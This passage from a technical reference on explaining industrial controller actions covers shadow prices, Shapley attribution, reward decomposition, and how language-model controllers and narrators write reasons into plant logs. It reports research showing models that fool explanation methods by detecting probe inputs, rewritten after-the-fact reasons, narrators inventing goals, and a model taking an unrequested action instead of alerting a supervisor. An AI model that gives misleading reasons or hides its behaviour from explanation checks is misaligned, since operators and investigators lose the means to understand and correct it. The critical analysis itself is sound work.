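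The solution also shows how much the constraint costs. One more cubic metre of cooling water per hour would raise the best feed from 10.5 to 10.85, so the *shadow price* of cooling water is 0.35 m³/h of feed per m³/h of water. A bigger feed pump would add nothing, so the shadow price of pump capacity is zero. Solvers produce these prices as a by-product. They attach a multiplier to each limit, here μ₁ for the pump and μ₂ for the heat balance, and form the Lagrangian

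L = f − μ₁(f − 12) − μ₂(f − 0.35w)

At the optimum the derivative with respect to f is zero, so μ₁ + μ₂ = 1. An inactive limit has a multiplier of zero, so at w = 30 we get μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 1. The best feed then changes with w at a rate of 0.35 × μ₂ = 0.35.

A shadow price is easy to misuse because it only applies near the current solution. The cooling water fell by 10 m³/h, but the fall from 40 to about 34.3 had no effect because the pump was still the tighter limit. Only the last 4.3 m³/h mattered, and 4.3 × 0.35 gives the actual cut of 1.5. Applying the shadow price to the full 10 m³/h would give 3.5, more than twice the actual cut.

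Real controllers have tens or hundreds of variables, and a list of active constraints doesn't show which valve or pump is holding which measurement at its limit. Siang and O'Connor therefore split each shadow price into contributions from the variables the controller is still free to move. In their small example, one constraint's shadow price of −56.22 is the sum of −81.37 from one such variable and +25.14 from another, so the first is mainly responsible for holding the constraint. An assignment algorithm then matches each active constraint to one variable.

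They applied this to 200 days of one-minute records from an industrial controller that adjusts 30 variables to keep 63 others within limits. One of the 30 was paired with the same limit 99.4 percent of the time. Another had its usual partner 96.4 percent of the time and a very unusual one 0.001 percent of the time, or about three minutes in total. An engineer would want to know about those three minutes but would be unlikely to find them in a table of set points. However, the pairings are partly a matter of interpretation. The researchers acknowledge that there is no accepted ground truth for them, and show that a change in costs can change the pairing even when the optimum stays the same. A cautious approach would be to log the active constraints and shadow prices as facts about the solved problem, and the pairings as an aid to interpreting it.

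With predictive control, the reason for an action may also be something forecast to happen. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, give the example of a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. It is 22 °C inside, but the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28 °C within three time steps, so the controller turns on the cooling now. An explanation based only on current readings will miss the reason, because none of them is abnormal.

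Their method, HCA, combines the multipliers with a map of physical relationships and a statistical search for time-lagged causes in historical data. It solves the optimisation again to check whether the constraint with the largest multiplier was necessary for the action. A language model then turns the result into prose. The next section covers the problems with this last step.

HCA was tested against LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods described below, on data from a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and ventilation, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The main measure was how well an explanation agreed with a human-written answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the greenhouse, HCA scored 0.478, LIME 0.311 and SHAP 0.304. HCA also scored highest in the other two domains, and a few days of tuning to a particular domain reportedly raised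 its score to about 0.88.

These results are encouraging for using the controller's own optimisation, but they don't show that the explanations were faithful. The experts who rated them agreed very little about accuracy (Krippendorff's α was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score, on which HCA got only 0.312 in the greenhouse and a simpler baseline got a perfect 1.000, but this score measures how closely an explanation sticks to the observations supplied with the question. An explanation could repeat "22 °C" correctly and score well even if it had nothing to do with why the cooling came on.

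HCA also tests possible reasons in a fixed order, with active safety constraints first and economics fourth, and bases the explanation on the first one that is supported. If a safety constraint and a price change both contributed to a feed cut, the log would lead with safety even if the price mattered more. Over a year, this could make safety seem a bigger factor in the controller's decisions than it is.

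### Neural networks and attribution

A neural network consists of thousands or millions of learned weights, with no rules or constraints that can be read directly, and a single weight means very little by itself. But anyone with a copy of the network can run it on any input, and attribution methods use this to estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

The most principled of these methods borrow the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For a network, the players are the inputs. Suppose the reactor's controller is a network that reads the cooling-water flow and the temperature. We take the readings from before the event as the baseline, and run the network with neither, one or both of them changed:

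| What changed | Flow (m³/h) | Temperature (°C) | Feed set by the network (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 81.8 | 12.0 |
| Flow only | 30 | 81.8 | 10.7 |
| Temperature only | 40 | 82.0 | 11.9 |
| Both | 30 | 82.0 | 10.5 |

The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in S have changed. The factorials are weights, and the result is the average effect of changing input i over all the orders in which the inputs could change.

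Two inputs can be changed in only two orders. Changing the flow first lowers the feed by 1.3 (from 12.0 to 10.7), and changing it after the temperature lowers the feed by 1.4 (from 11.9 to 10.5), so the flow's average effect is −1.35. The temperature's effects are −0.1 and −0.2, which average −0.15. The two averages add up to the full cut of 1.5, and the flow accounts for 90 percent of it.

Part of this exact-looking split is convention. Changing the two inputs separately would lower the feed by 1.3 and 0.1, or 1.4 in total. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both change, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for often overlooking such interactions, which are common in water systems because the sensors and pumps are connected. The interaction is small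 in the reactor's case, but if the network cut the feed only when both readings changed, each input would get half the credit, and the log wouldn't show that changing only one would have had no effect.

The choice of baseline matters more. Suppose the cooling had been weak for weeks, and the engineer used the monthly averages of 30 m³/h and 81.8 °C as the baseline. The flow equals its baseline, so its Shapley value is zero, and the temperature accounts for the entire −0.2 difference from the network's baseline output of 10.7. The log would then list the temperature as the only reason, even though the network, readings and command are the same. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why the feed was lower than a minute ago and the other why it was lower than usual this month. An entry that gives Shapley values without their baseline is therefore close to meaningless.

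Computing Shapley values exactly for a controller with 30 inputs requires running about a billion combinations, so in practice engineers use approximations, mostly from a family called SHAP. LIME varies the inputs slightly around the case in question and fits a simple model to the results. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, tried several such methods on one controller. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to run three 30 kW air compressors at a tool factory, using a simulator based on about two weeks of measurements. The network's inputs were the air pressure, demand forecasts and the current load on each compressor. In a simulation of a representative day, it used about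 4 percent less energy than the factory's existing controller. The researchers then calculated average gradients over 800 random states and SHAP values over 120, and tested whether the network responded sensibly to hand-made situations.

The methods mostly ranked pressure as the most important input. In the version with three compressors and three forecast values, however, SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above the first demand forecast, while gradients ranked that forecast above the load on every compressor. This difference need not be an error, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, and SHAP measures the effect of moving it away from a baseline. But an operator would reasonably want to know whether the controller was reacting to the forecast or to the compressor, and the two methods gave different answers.

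Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a barely trained version of the network, and the compressor load came out as the most important input. They conclude that such analyses are only informative once a controller performs reasonably well. But a barely trained network probably does respond to the wrong things, so the ranking could be accurate and the analysis informative. If engineers take plausible rankings as evidence that a method works and dismiss implausible ones as noise, they can never use it to detect a faulty controller.

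Studies of water treatment provide more data on disagreement, although their networks detect anomalies and don't control anything. Most use SWaT, a small working treatment plant built for security research, where researchers tampered with known components and recorded what happened. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes work at the University of Bristol in which two detectors together found 40 of 41 attacks. SHAP, LIME and two other methods were used to explain the alarms, but the article gives no figure for how often the explanations were right.

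*ShaTS* (2025) does give such figures. It compares ordinary SHAP with a Shapley method designed for time series. Three of the attacks show the range:

| What the attackers tampered with | Ranked first by ShaTS | Ranked first by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A valve in stage 1 (MV101) | Tank level in stage 1 (31.4%) | Flow in stage 1 (16.6%) |
| A pump in stage 1 (P102) | The same pump (82.1%) | The same pump (11.6%) |
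| A valve in stage 5 (MV504) | Pressure in stage 5 (13.9%) | Flow in stage 1 (20.0%) |

A technician who followed SHAP for the valve in stage 5 would have started at the wrong end of the plant. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports attack-by-attack results for a newer method. Among 24 attacks numbered between 1 and 29, the method's three top-ranked components included everything the attackers had tampered with in 7 cases, part of it in 7, and none of it in 10. These results fit the conclusion of the literature survey in Dutta's master's dissertation, *AXIS* (2025), that no single attribution method is consistently reliable on industrial data.

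These numbers are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because scoring attributions against the attacked component measures how useful the attributions are for finding the attack. If attackers close a valve and the tank level starts to fall, the detector may well have responded to the level. An attribution that names the level sensor would then explain the alarm faithfully but be a poor guide to the attack.

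### Surrogate trees and reward decomposition

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. For the reactor, an engineer could run the network on 100,000 recorded situations and fit a decision tree to its outputs. One branch might be "if cooling-water flow is below 34 m³/h, cut the feed". The tree is easy to read, and the engineer can measure how often its outputs match the network's.

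Suppose the tree agrees with the network in 95 percent of the recorded situations. The other 5 percent are probably not spread evenly. Most records come from ordinary operation, so the tree will imitate the network best then, and less well during the unusual events that interest investigators. Bezold and colleagues raise the same concern about readable surrogates, which may work well only where training data are dense. A plant could reduce the problem by having its software check, for each logged action, whether the tree and the network gave the same command. The tree's reason is certainly wrong if the commands differ, but it may still be wrong if they match, since two models can arrive at 10.5 through different calculations.

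*Reward decomposition* shows what an action was expected to achieve. A reinforcement-learning controller maximises its total future reward, which engineers usually build from several parts. Suppose the reactor's reward has one part for production and another for avoiding overheating. At 03:14:07, a feed of 12.0 has an expected total of 70, with 100 for production and −30 for overheating. A feed of 10.5 has an expected total of 86, with 88 for production and −2 for overheating. Cutting the feed to 10.5 is better by 16 points, because it loses 12 points for production but avoids 28 points of overheating penalty. An operator can understand this reason and dispute it, for example by arguing that the overheating penalty is too high.

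Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, split the expected reward in two ways at once, by component and by time. They write it as

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ ]

where s is the state of the plant, a the action, rₜ,ₖ the reward from component k at time t, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the same two splits and credits the division by component to work by Juozapaitis and colleagues from 2019.

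Kim and colleagues tested their system on a simulation of four connected water tanks. A network sets the voltage of two pumps to hold the levels of the two lower tanks, and the reward penalises errors in those levels and abrupt changes in voltage. In one case, attribution showed that pump 1 was responding mainly to the error in tank 2, and pump 2 to the error in tank 1. This can happen because each pump feeds more than one tank, so the loops interact. The decomposition showed that the controller first concentrated on the level of tank 2 and only later reduced both errors together. Kim and colleagues checked these explanations qualitatively, which provides limited reassurance.

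The network that sets the voltages learned from predicted rewards during training, but in operation it converts tank levels directly into voltages. The explanation software simulates the future and adds up the rewards only after the network has chosen the voltages. The decomposed reward therefore quantifies the action's goal, in the sense of the first section, but isn't its cause. If the network had made a mistake, the software could still report any benefits the mistaken action happened to have.

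Even researchers have been mistaken about what a given calculation explains. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues from first principles that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. A log should therefore state which quantity its explanation divides among the readings, because the readings that made the network choose 10.5 may not be the ones that made it a good choice.

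### Should plants use controllers that need explaining?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read from the start.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the opaque one. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user usually can't tell whether the current case is one of them. She also holds that with well-structured data and meaningful inputs, the difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models is often small or absent, though many people assume that readable models perform worse. Temperatures, flows and pressures are highly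 structured data, so her argument seems to apply better to process control than to tasks such as face recognition.

Work on deceiving explanation methods strengthens her case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race when they received data about real people. Both methods query a model with many artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. The classifiers recognised the artificial inputs and switched to a harmless rule, which the explanations then tended to show. A supplier could use a similar trick to hide that a controller followed the electricity price when it wasn't supposed to. Misleading explanations can also arise without deceit. Some of the combinations that an attribution method tries, such as no cooling water and a perfectly steady temperature, may never occur in the plant, and nobody trained the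 network to handle them sensibly.

However, the deception requires a dishonest supplier, and a plant can make it harder by testing the controller on situations the plant has recorded. Attribution is also useful for finding faults, even if it's unreliable as a record of reasons. An engineer who learns that a controller depends heavily on an unrelated pump can investigate that directly, and loses only an afternoon if the lead is false.

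Readable models can be hard to understand too. Every gain, cost and limit in the linear programs that Siang and O'Connor studied is open to inspection, yet operators still switch the programs off because they can't tell why the feed is falling. Rudin would presumably answer that a program with 30 variables to move and 63 to keep within limits isn't interpretable in her sense. That's fair, but it means that being able to read a model's equations isn't enough, and large plants will need software that explains their controllers whether or not a neural network is involved. Open equations still give that software an exact basis for its explanations.

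The remaining argument for neural networks is that they sometimes perform better. The compressor study found a 4 percent saving over the factory's existing controller, but we learn little from it about how well a carefully designed readable controller would have done. Before accepting an opaque controller, a plant could reasonably ask the supplier to compare it with a readable one designed with that care.

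Some compromises also keep both the learning and the readability. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to operation recipes, the written procedures that chemical plants already follow. If a program learns to cut the reactor's feed at a cooling-water flow of 32 m³/h instead of 28, the result is still a numerical rule that can be quoted exactly in the log. Recipes also help with hard limits. According to the same paper, reinforcement learning in practice mostly handles limits through penalties in the reward, which discourage a controller from crossing them but don't prevent it. In a recipe, an engineer can write the limit as a separate line.

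For a reactor like the one in the example, Rudin's position seems right. The controller reads only two measurements, and an engineer can write the relevant heat balance as f ≤ 0.35w. A neural network would have to perform much better to justify replacing that inequality with estimates of −1.35 and −0.15 that depend on the baseline.

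## How do language models write reasons into the log?

Computed reasons are rule numbers, active constraints or percentages, which someone still has to turn into a sentence. A language model can write the sentence directly, for any controller and any action, whether the model serves as the controller or as a narrator model.

Either could have written "reactor temperature rising". To judge how far to trust this as a reason for the command, a reader needs to know what information the model had when it wrote the sentence and whether the command already existed.

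### From the event log to a command

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a plant needs other software to turn measurements into words and words into valve movements. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, describe such software for a laboratory production line in Stuttgart, where language models move workpieces between conveyors and storage shelves. Each decision goes through the same steps:

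1. An observer program watches the measurements and turns certain changes into time-stamped sentences. One from the Stuttgart line is "A carrier passes BG56", BG56 being a proximity sensor. For the reactor, it could be "03:14:05 Cooling-water flow fell to 30 m³/h".
2. A filter passes on only the sentences that concern the equipment this model controls.
3. The software adds standing instructions to form the prompt, the text that the model receives. The instructions describe the model's role, the sensors and actuators, the commands it may use, the operating procedure and the output format.
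4. The model writes a short record with two named fields, a reason and a command.
5. The software extracts the command, executes it and adds the result to the event log, so that it can appear in the prompt for the next decision.

For the reactor, the record in step 4 might be:

`{"reason": "Cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h", "command": "set_feed(10.5)"}`

The first step limits what the model can truthfully write. If no engineer had defined a sentence for the cooling water, the prompt would contain only the temperature. The model might still cut the feed, but the best reason it could give would be "reactor temperature rising". Writing the sentences also involves interpretation. Xia and colleagues point out that the same electrical signal can mean "motor on" at the device level and "logistics task starts" at the production planning level. An engineer picks one of these descriptions, and the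 model may later repeat it as its own reason.

The operating procedure in the prompt could include Rule 17 from the previous section, which sets the feed to 10.5 when the cooling-water flow is below 32 m³/h. The logged reason might then look just like the trace of a fixed rule. Unlike a fixed rule, which fires whenever its condition holds, a language model doesn't always follow its instructions. In the Stuttgart tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct command in all the routine cases that the procedure covered, but two models from Mistral did so in fewer than 40 percent.

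### Checks between the model and the valve

Because of such errors, designers usually put checks between the model and the equipment. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), the software tests each command on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, and a validator compares the result with the limits. If the command fails, another language model rewrites the prompt to include the reason, and the first model tries again. After a set number of failures, control goes to a cautious fallback program or a person.

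In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) gives the language model less authority. The model only observes and proposes actions, which conventional programs verify and execute. These programs check each proposal against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows how its vessels, pipes and valves connect. If the proposal is to move a valve, they check whether the valve exists, whether it can be moved, and what lies downstream of it.

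If the reactor's command passes such checks unchanged, the reason and the command in the log still belong together. Otherwise the log can become misleading in several ways:

- *The validator alters the command.* The model writes "cooling lost, cutting feed to 9.0", and the validator raises the value to the permitted minimum of 10.5. The log now pairs a reason for 9.0 with a command of 10.5.
- *The validator rejects the command and the model tries again.* Told that 9.0 is too low, the model proposes 10.5 and writes "cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h". This may be the true reason for cutting the feed, but it omits why the feed stopped at 10.5.
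- *An interlock overrides the command.* If the flow then drops below 15 m³/h, the interlock stops the feed. The model's reason is still the latest one in the log, though it has nothing to do with the shutdown.

### One token at a time

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can always pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Vyas and Mercangöz used settings close to the first option to make their results easier to reproduce.

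For a prompt x and output tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole text is

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token depends on the earlier ones and never on the later ones, which is why the order of the fields matters. Let r be the reason and c the command. If the model writes the reason first, then

P(r, c | x) = P(r | x) × P(c | x, r)

and if it writes the command first,

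P(r, c | x) = P(c | x) × P(r | x, c)

In the second case, the probability of c isn't conditioned on r. The model writes the command before the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced it.

In the first case, the reason can influence the command but doesn't have to. Suppose the reactor's model cuts the feed to 10.5 in 90 percent of runs after writing "cooling-water flow low", but in only 30 percent after writing "reactor temperature rising". The sentence then makes a big difference to the command. If the model instead made the cut in 90 percent of runs after either sentence, the sentence would have no effect, and the model would be responding directly to the events in the prompt. A single log entry would look the same in both situations. A later section covers experiments on how often written reasoning affects what follows it.

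A reason written after the command may still be faithful, because the model still has the prompt and can draw on what it computed while producing the command. But the model also tends to write a reason that fits the command. Suppose the software samples a command to which the model gave a probability of 5 percent. The main reason for that command is chance, yet the model will probably still write a sensible explanation about cooling water.

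Xia and colleagues instruct their models to write the reason before the command. They expect this to help the model choose, make the system more transparent, and provide more text for later training. These expectations are sensible, but a reader of the log may not be able to tell which the model wrote first, because some programs sort a record's fields alphabetically, which puts "command" before "reason".

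### Five kinds of text

The "reason" in a log could be any of five kinds of text. In the first four rows of this table, a language model controls the reactor.

| Kind of text | When a model writes it | What it can draw on | What it might write for the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the action | Before the command | The prompt | "Temperature 82.0, mid-band. Flow down from 40 to 30. Heat balance allows 0.35 × 30 = 10.5. Cut feed to 10.5." |
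| Reason in the same output | Before or after the command | The prompt and any earlier reasoning | "Cooling-water flow down to 30 m³/h" |
| Summary of hidden reasoning | After the reasoning | The reasoning | "Checked cooling and temperature, then lowered the feed" |
| Later answer to "why?" | Minutes or months after the command | Whatever the software supplies again | "The reactor was heating up, so I lowered the feed" |
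| Narrator's explanation | After another controller's command | Usually the readings and the command | "The controller lowered the feed in response to rising temperature" |

If the reasoning is faithful, it is the most informative of these, because it shows where 10.5 came from and that the model considered the temperature and set it aside. A one-line reason field is too short to include either.

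Some providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The summary in the table mentions both cooling and temperature, so a reader can't tell that the model dismissed the temperature in its reasoning. The plant can't check either, because it never receives the original. If another model writes the summary, that model is in effect a narrator with unusually good access to the reasoning. A plant that logs such a summary should at least label it as one.

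People can easily overrate an explanation that a language model gives after the event, because it seems to come from the controller itself. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software must supply any earlier information again. If an investigator asks "why did you cut the feed?" and the software supplies only the old log entry, the model can do little more than elaborate on that entry. If the supplier has updated the model since then, the answer comes from a model that was not controlling the reactor that night.

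A narrator can also be part of the same system as the controller. In Xia and colleagues' system, one language model reads the event log and writes summaries for users. The published excerpts of that log contain the commands but not the reasons that came with them. If the full log also leaves out the reasons, the summarising model has to infer what another model had already written.

### Discarded and rewritten reasons

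Software can also change a reason before anyone reads it. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), language models decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and gave a one-sentence reason each time. The software then sampled the action from the model's probabilities for the two options instead of using the answer the model wrote. If the probability of dismissal was 55 percent, the model might write a reason for dismissing the alert while the software selected "escalate".

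The researchers report on 144,356 decisions. In the 92,874 decisions where other models could read the reasons, the action contradicted the reason 27.2 percent of the time. The software discarded all of these contradictory reasons. In 11.0 percent of these 92,874 decisions, it had the model write a new reason for the action already drawn, and in the other 16.2 percent it left the reason empty. In the 51,482 decisions where the reasons stayed hidden, the action contradicted the reason only 3.3 percent of the time.

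Magistrali and Shani attribute the contradictions to their way of drawing actions, so these rates don't show how often a plant's controller would contradict itself. They also call the rewritten reasons post hoc justifications. A plant might be tempted to use the same procedure without the label, because an operator who sees "holding feed at 12.0" next to a command of 10.5 will complain. Every entry would then match its command and the log would look more reliable, but nobody could tell which entries were after-the-fact justifications. It would be better to keep both the original and the rewritten reasons, since a contradiction may well be the first sign of a software fault.

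### What the prototypes measured

Published tests of language-model controllers mostly measure whether the commands were correct. Xia and colleagues also had people rate the plausibility of each reason from 1 to 5. They wrote 100 test cases for their production line, of which 68 were routine and 32 were unexpected events such as a missing part or a failed sensor. A command counted as correct if it matched a reference answer.

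| Model, without extra training | Correct commands, all cases | Plausibility, all cases | Correct commands, unexpected events | Plausibility, unexpected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 4.7 | 41% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 4.3 | 50% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 70% | 4.0 | 38% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% | 3.7 | 69% | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 2.9 | 63% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 2.8 | 3% | 2.2 |
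| Mixtral 8x7B | 29% | 2.4 | 19% | 2.3 |

Across all cases, the ranking by plausibility is the same as the ranking by correct commands. Xia explains in the dissertation that a high plausibility score reflects both a correct command and a justified reason, so part of this link comes from the definition. The matching rankings are therefore only limited evidence that an operator can use a convincing reason as a sign of a correct command.

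The link is also much weaker for unexpected events, when an operator would need it most. GPT-4o and Qwen2 7B both scored 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility, but GPT-4o got 13 of the 32 commands right and Qwen2 7B got 22. Even if raters gave full marks to the reasons for GPT-4o's 13 correct commands, the reasons for its 19 wrong ones must have averaged at least 3.2.

In one example from the dissertation, the model gave a fairly plausible reason for a wrong command. A conveyor failed to move forward, and the model should have alerted a supervisor. Instead, it ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds and wrote that it was trying to clear a potential jam. Raters gave this reason a 3. The reason may have been perfectly faithful, but neither of the two scores would show that.

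After training, GPT-4o reached 100 percent correct commands and a plausibility of 5.0, and Llama 3 8B reached 96 percent and 4.9. The team seems to have trained and tested on the same 100 cases, so these figures mainly show that the models can learn a fixed set of answers. The training material also contained a reference reason for each command. A model trained this way learns what an engineer would write in a given situation, which makes its reasons more plausible but doesn't necessarily connect them any better to its choice of command.

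All seven models are at least two years old. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times, and there are newer Qwen and Llama models too, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. A better model will probably give more correct commands and more plausible reasons, but this kind of test still wouldn't measure whether the reasons are faithful.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested only commands. In their first experiment, models had to find a route from a fault state back to normal operation through a diagram of permitted steps. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries. A small Llama 3.2 model did so in only 30 percent of the largest diagrams, and it often failed by proposing a route it had already tried.

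In the second experiment, models set the power of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. According to the paper's abstract, the models performed similarly to a PID controller, but their reported errors were larger. On the real heaters, the average temperature error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID. In the simulation, it was 0.62 degrees with GPT-3.5, 0.82 with the newer GPT-4o, and 0.21 with PID. A decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average, which is tolerable for a slow heater but far too long for many control loops.

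The validators made GPT-3.5 try again 59 times on the real heaters. After a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best command available. A log of this system could therefore contain a persuasive reason for a command that never passed the validators' checks.

Nobody rated the models' written reasoning, but Vyas and Mercangöz print some of it, and it contains mistakes. One calculation ignores the heat that the heaters lose to the room. In a 30-second comparison, a model's predicted temperature ended up 3.3 degrees too high. In another case, a model gave both heaters the same power even though one was already hotter. If the models did use these calculations to choose the power, the reasoning was faithful but wrong. Such reasoning is still useful to an engineer, who can see which term is missing and add it to the instructions.

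In Schall's 50 runs across five simulated scenarios, the language model proposed something unsafe in 10 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the scenario. The conventional programs caught every unsafe proposal of the kinds they covered, and also every such fault in a set of 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test them. This is good evidence for not letting the model control the valves directly. But looking up a valve in a diagram checks only the command, not the reason the model gives for it. The proposal "cut feed to 10.5 because reactor temperature is above 85 °C" could pass even though the temperature was 82.0 °C, because the cut is harmless.

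### Narrating another controller

The idea of a narrator predates today's language models. In 2017 Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played the video game Frogger. They trained a neural network to translate game situations and moves into similar sentences, and used it to explain the moves of a program that had learned the game by trial and error. They called this rationalisation and said it was meant to explain a move as a human player might. They did not claim that it revealed how the program had chosen the move.

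The most detailed industrial example comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on a simulation of the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One network takes in the temperature and heat load of three groups of servers in a cabinet. It sets the coolant's temperature and its flow or pressure, and divides the coolant among the groups. A language model receives these readings and settings and writes an explanation.

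Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling* states that the company wants the explanations to be accurate and useful as well as coherent. The company's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation* presents 11 explanations, each with a comment from a data-centre expert, but gives no overall score. Naug and colleagues list faithfulness among the criteria, but they define it as agreement with the readings and the action. The expert judged accuracy and plausibility, as this reference's first section defines them, and nobody compared the explanations with what the network had computed.

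The published examples show how much an expert can miss when judging this way. In one, which the expert called one of the better examples, the narrator writes that branch 2 is fairly cool, "allowing the controller to redistribute cooling capacity toward more loaded or hotter branches". In fact, the network had allocated 61 percent of the coolant to branch 2, which had the highest heat load of the three branches.

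In another case, the network had set an unusually high pressure at a time of low load. The narrator suggested that it was responding to "a global system parameter not visible in this local state", and the expert found this "insightful and plausible". But Naug and colleagues list only the temperatures and heat loads of the server groups as this network's inputs, so it could hardly have responded to such a parameter.

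The narrator also seems to have got the network's goal wrong. Several explanations credit the network with saving energy, and the expert agreed in one case that it was "clearly prioritizing energy savings". According to Naug and colleagues, this network's reward depended only on server temperatures, and saving energy was the task of a separate network that controls the cooling towers. Other explanations mention decarbonisation and social benefits, which weren't part of either reward.

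Some errors can be spotted without an expert. Naug and colleagues print seven further explanations, and in at least three the narrator names the wrong branch as the one that gets the most coolant. The differences were only one percentage point, but a simple program would have picked the right branch. In Hewlett Packard Enterprise's 11 examples, the expert also endorsed one explanation that treats a very low pressure setting as a sign of aggressive cooling and another that treats a very high setting the same way.

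Two models may explain the state of the same plant differently. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Agentic Explainable Control* compares Llama 3.1 with Qwen 3 8B, a successor to one of the models tested in Stuttgart. Llama's explanation described a stable system that needed no further action, while Qwen's included a warning that the cooling towers were running at very low capacity and that one cabinet was 13.6 degrees off its target. Yet Qwen's short explanation, apparently of the same situation, put all temperatures within the normal range.

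The narrator was more useful when it criticized the network's actions. In four of the 11 examples it described the action as wasteful, for instance because most of the coolant was going to servers that were already cold, and the expert agreed each time. An operator can check such a warning against the readings without knowing what caused the action, because the warning is about whether the action was justified. Operators do need to check, since one of the four is the doubtful warning about low pressure.

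Naug and colleagues also tried replacing the network with a language model, which they trained on records of the network's readings and settings. The best version, based on Qwen, kept the servers cooler and used less power than the original network. The language model both chooses the settings and writes the reasons for them, so there is no need for a separate model to explain them. But the training records show only what the old network did, so the new model's reasons can't explain why the old network did it.

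A narrator does better if it receives a computed reason along with the readings, as in HCA, the method for explaining predictive controllers in the previous section. For the reactor's linear program, the narrator would receive the active constraint, which was the heat balance at a cooling-water flow of 30 m³/h. It might then write "Feed limited by cooling water at 30 m³/h to prevent overheating and support environmental compliance". The first half accurately reports the calculation, but the narrator has added the second half. Given the heat limit, "to prevent overheating" is a fair description of the designers' goal, but nothing the narrator received supports "environmental compliance". A program can check the number 30 against the computed reason, but it can't easily recognise an invented purpose. For an entry this short, a plant could avoid the problem by using a fixed template, "Feed limited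 by [constraint], [value]", instead of a language model.

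## What are written reasons worth to operators and investigators?

A template such as "Feed limited by [constraint], [value]" can only express reasons that its designer anticipated. Plants still keep shift logs, even though computers store every measurement, partly because operators can use free text to record reasons that no template covers. Accident investigators and a few researchers have studied those logs closely, and their findings are a useful guide to what to expect from machine-written reasons.

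### What a sentence can add

Suppose a person had cut the reactor's feed and written this in the shift log:

> "Cut feed to 10.5, cooling water down to 30. Didn't open the bypass, fitters on it till 6. That flow meter read low last week too, so I've asked for a hand check. Leave feed alone until they call."

The historian already records both numbers, but not the link between them. The rest of the entry appears nowhere in the plant's signals. No sensor records that fitters are working on the bypass, or that the operator considered opening it. The doubt about the flow meter may matter most. If the hand check finds 40 m³/h, the cut was unnecessary, and a colleague who had seen only the trend would have had no reason to suspect that. Nobody could infer the instruction in the last sentence from a set point that stays at 10.5.

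People can also search text. An engineer who searches for "flow meter" six months later may find that four shifts complained about the same instrument, provided they all used that term rather than "FT-12" or "the cooling reading".

A language-model controller could write such an entry only if its software supplied the maintenance schedule and last week's log.

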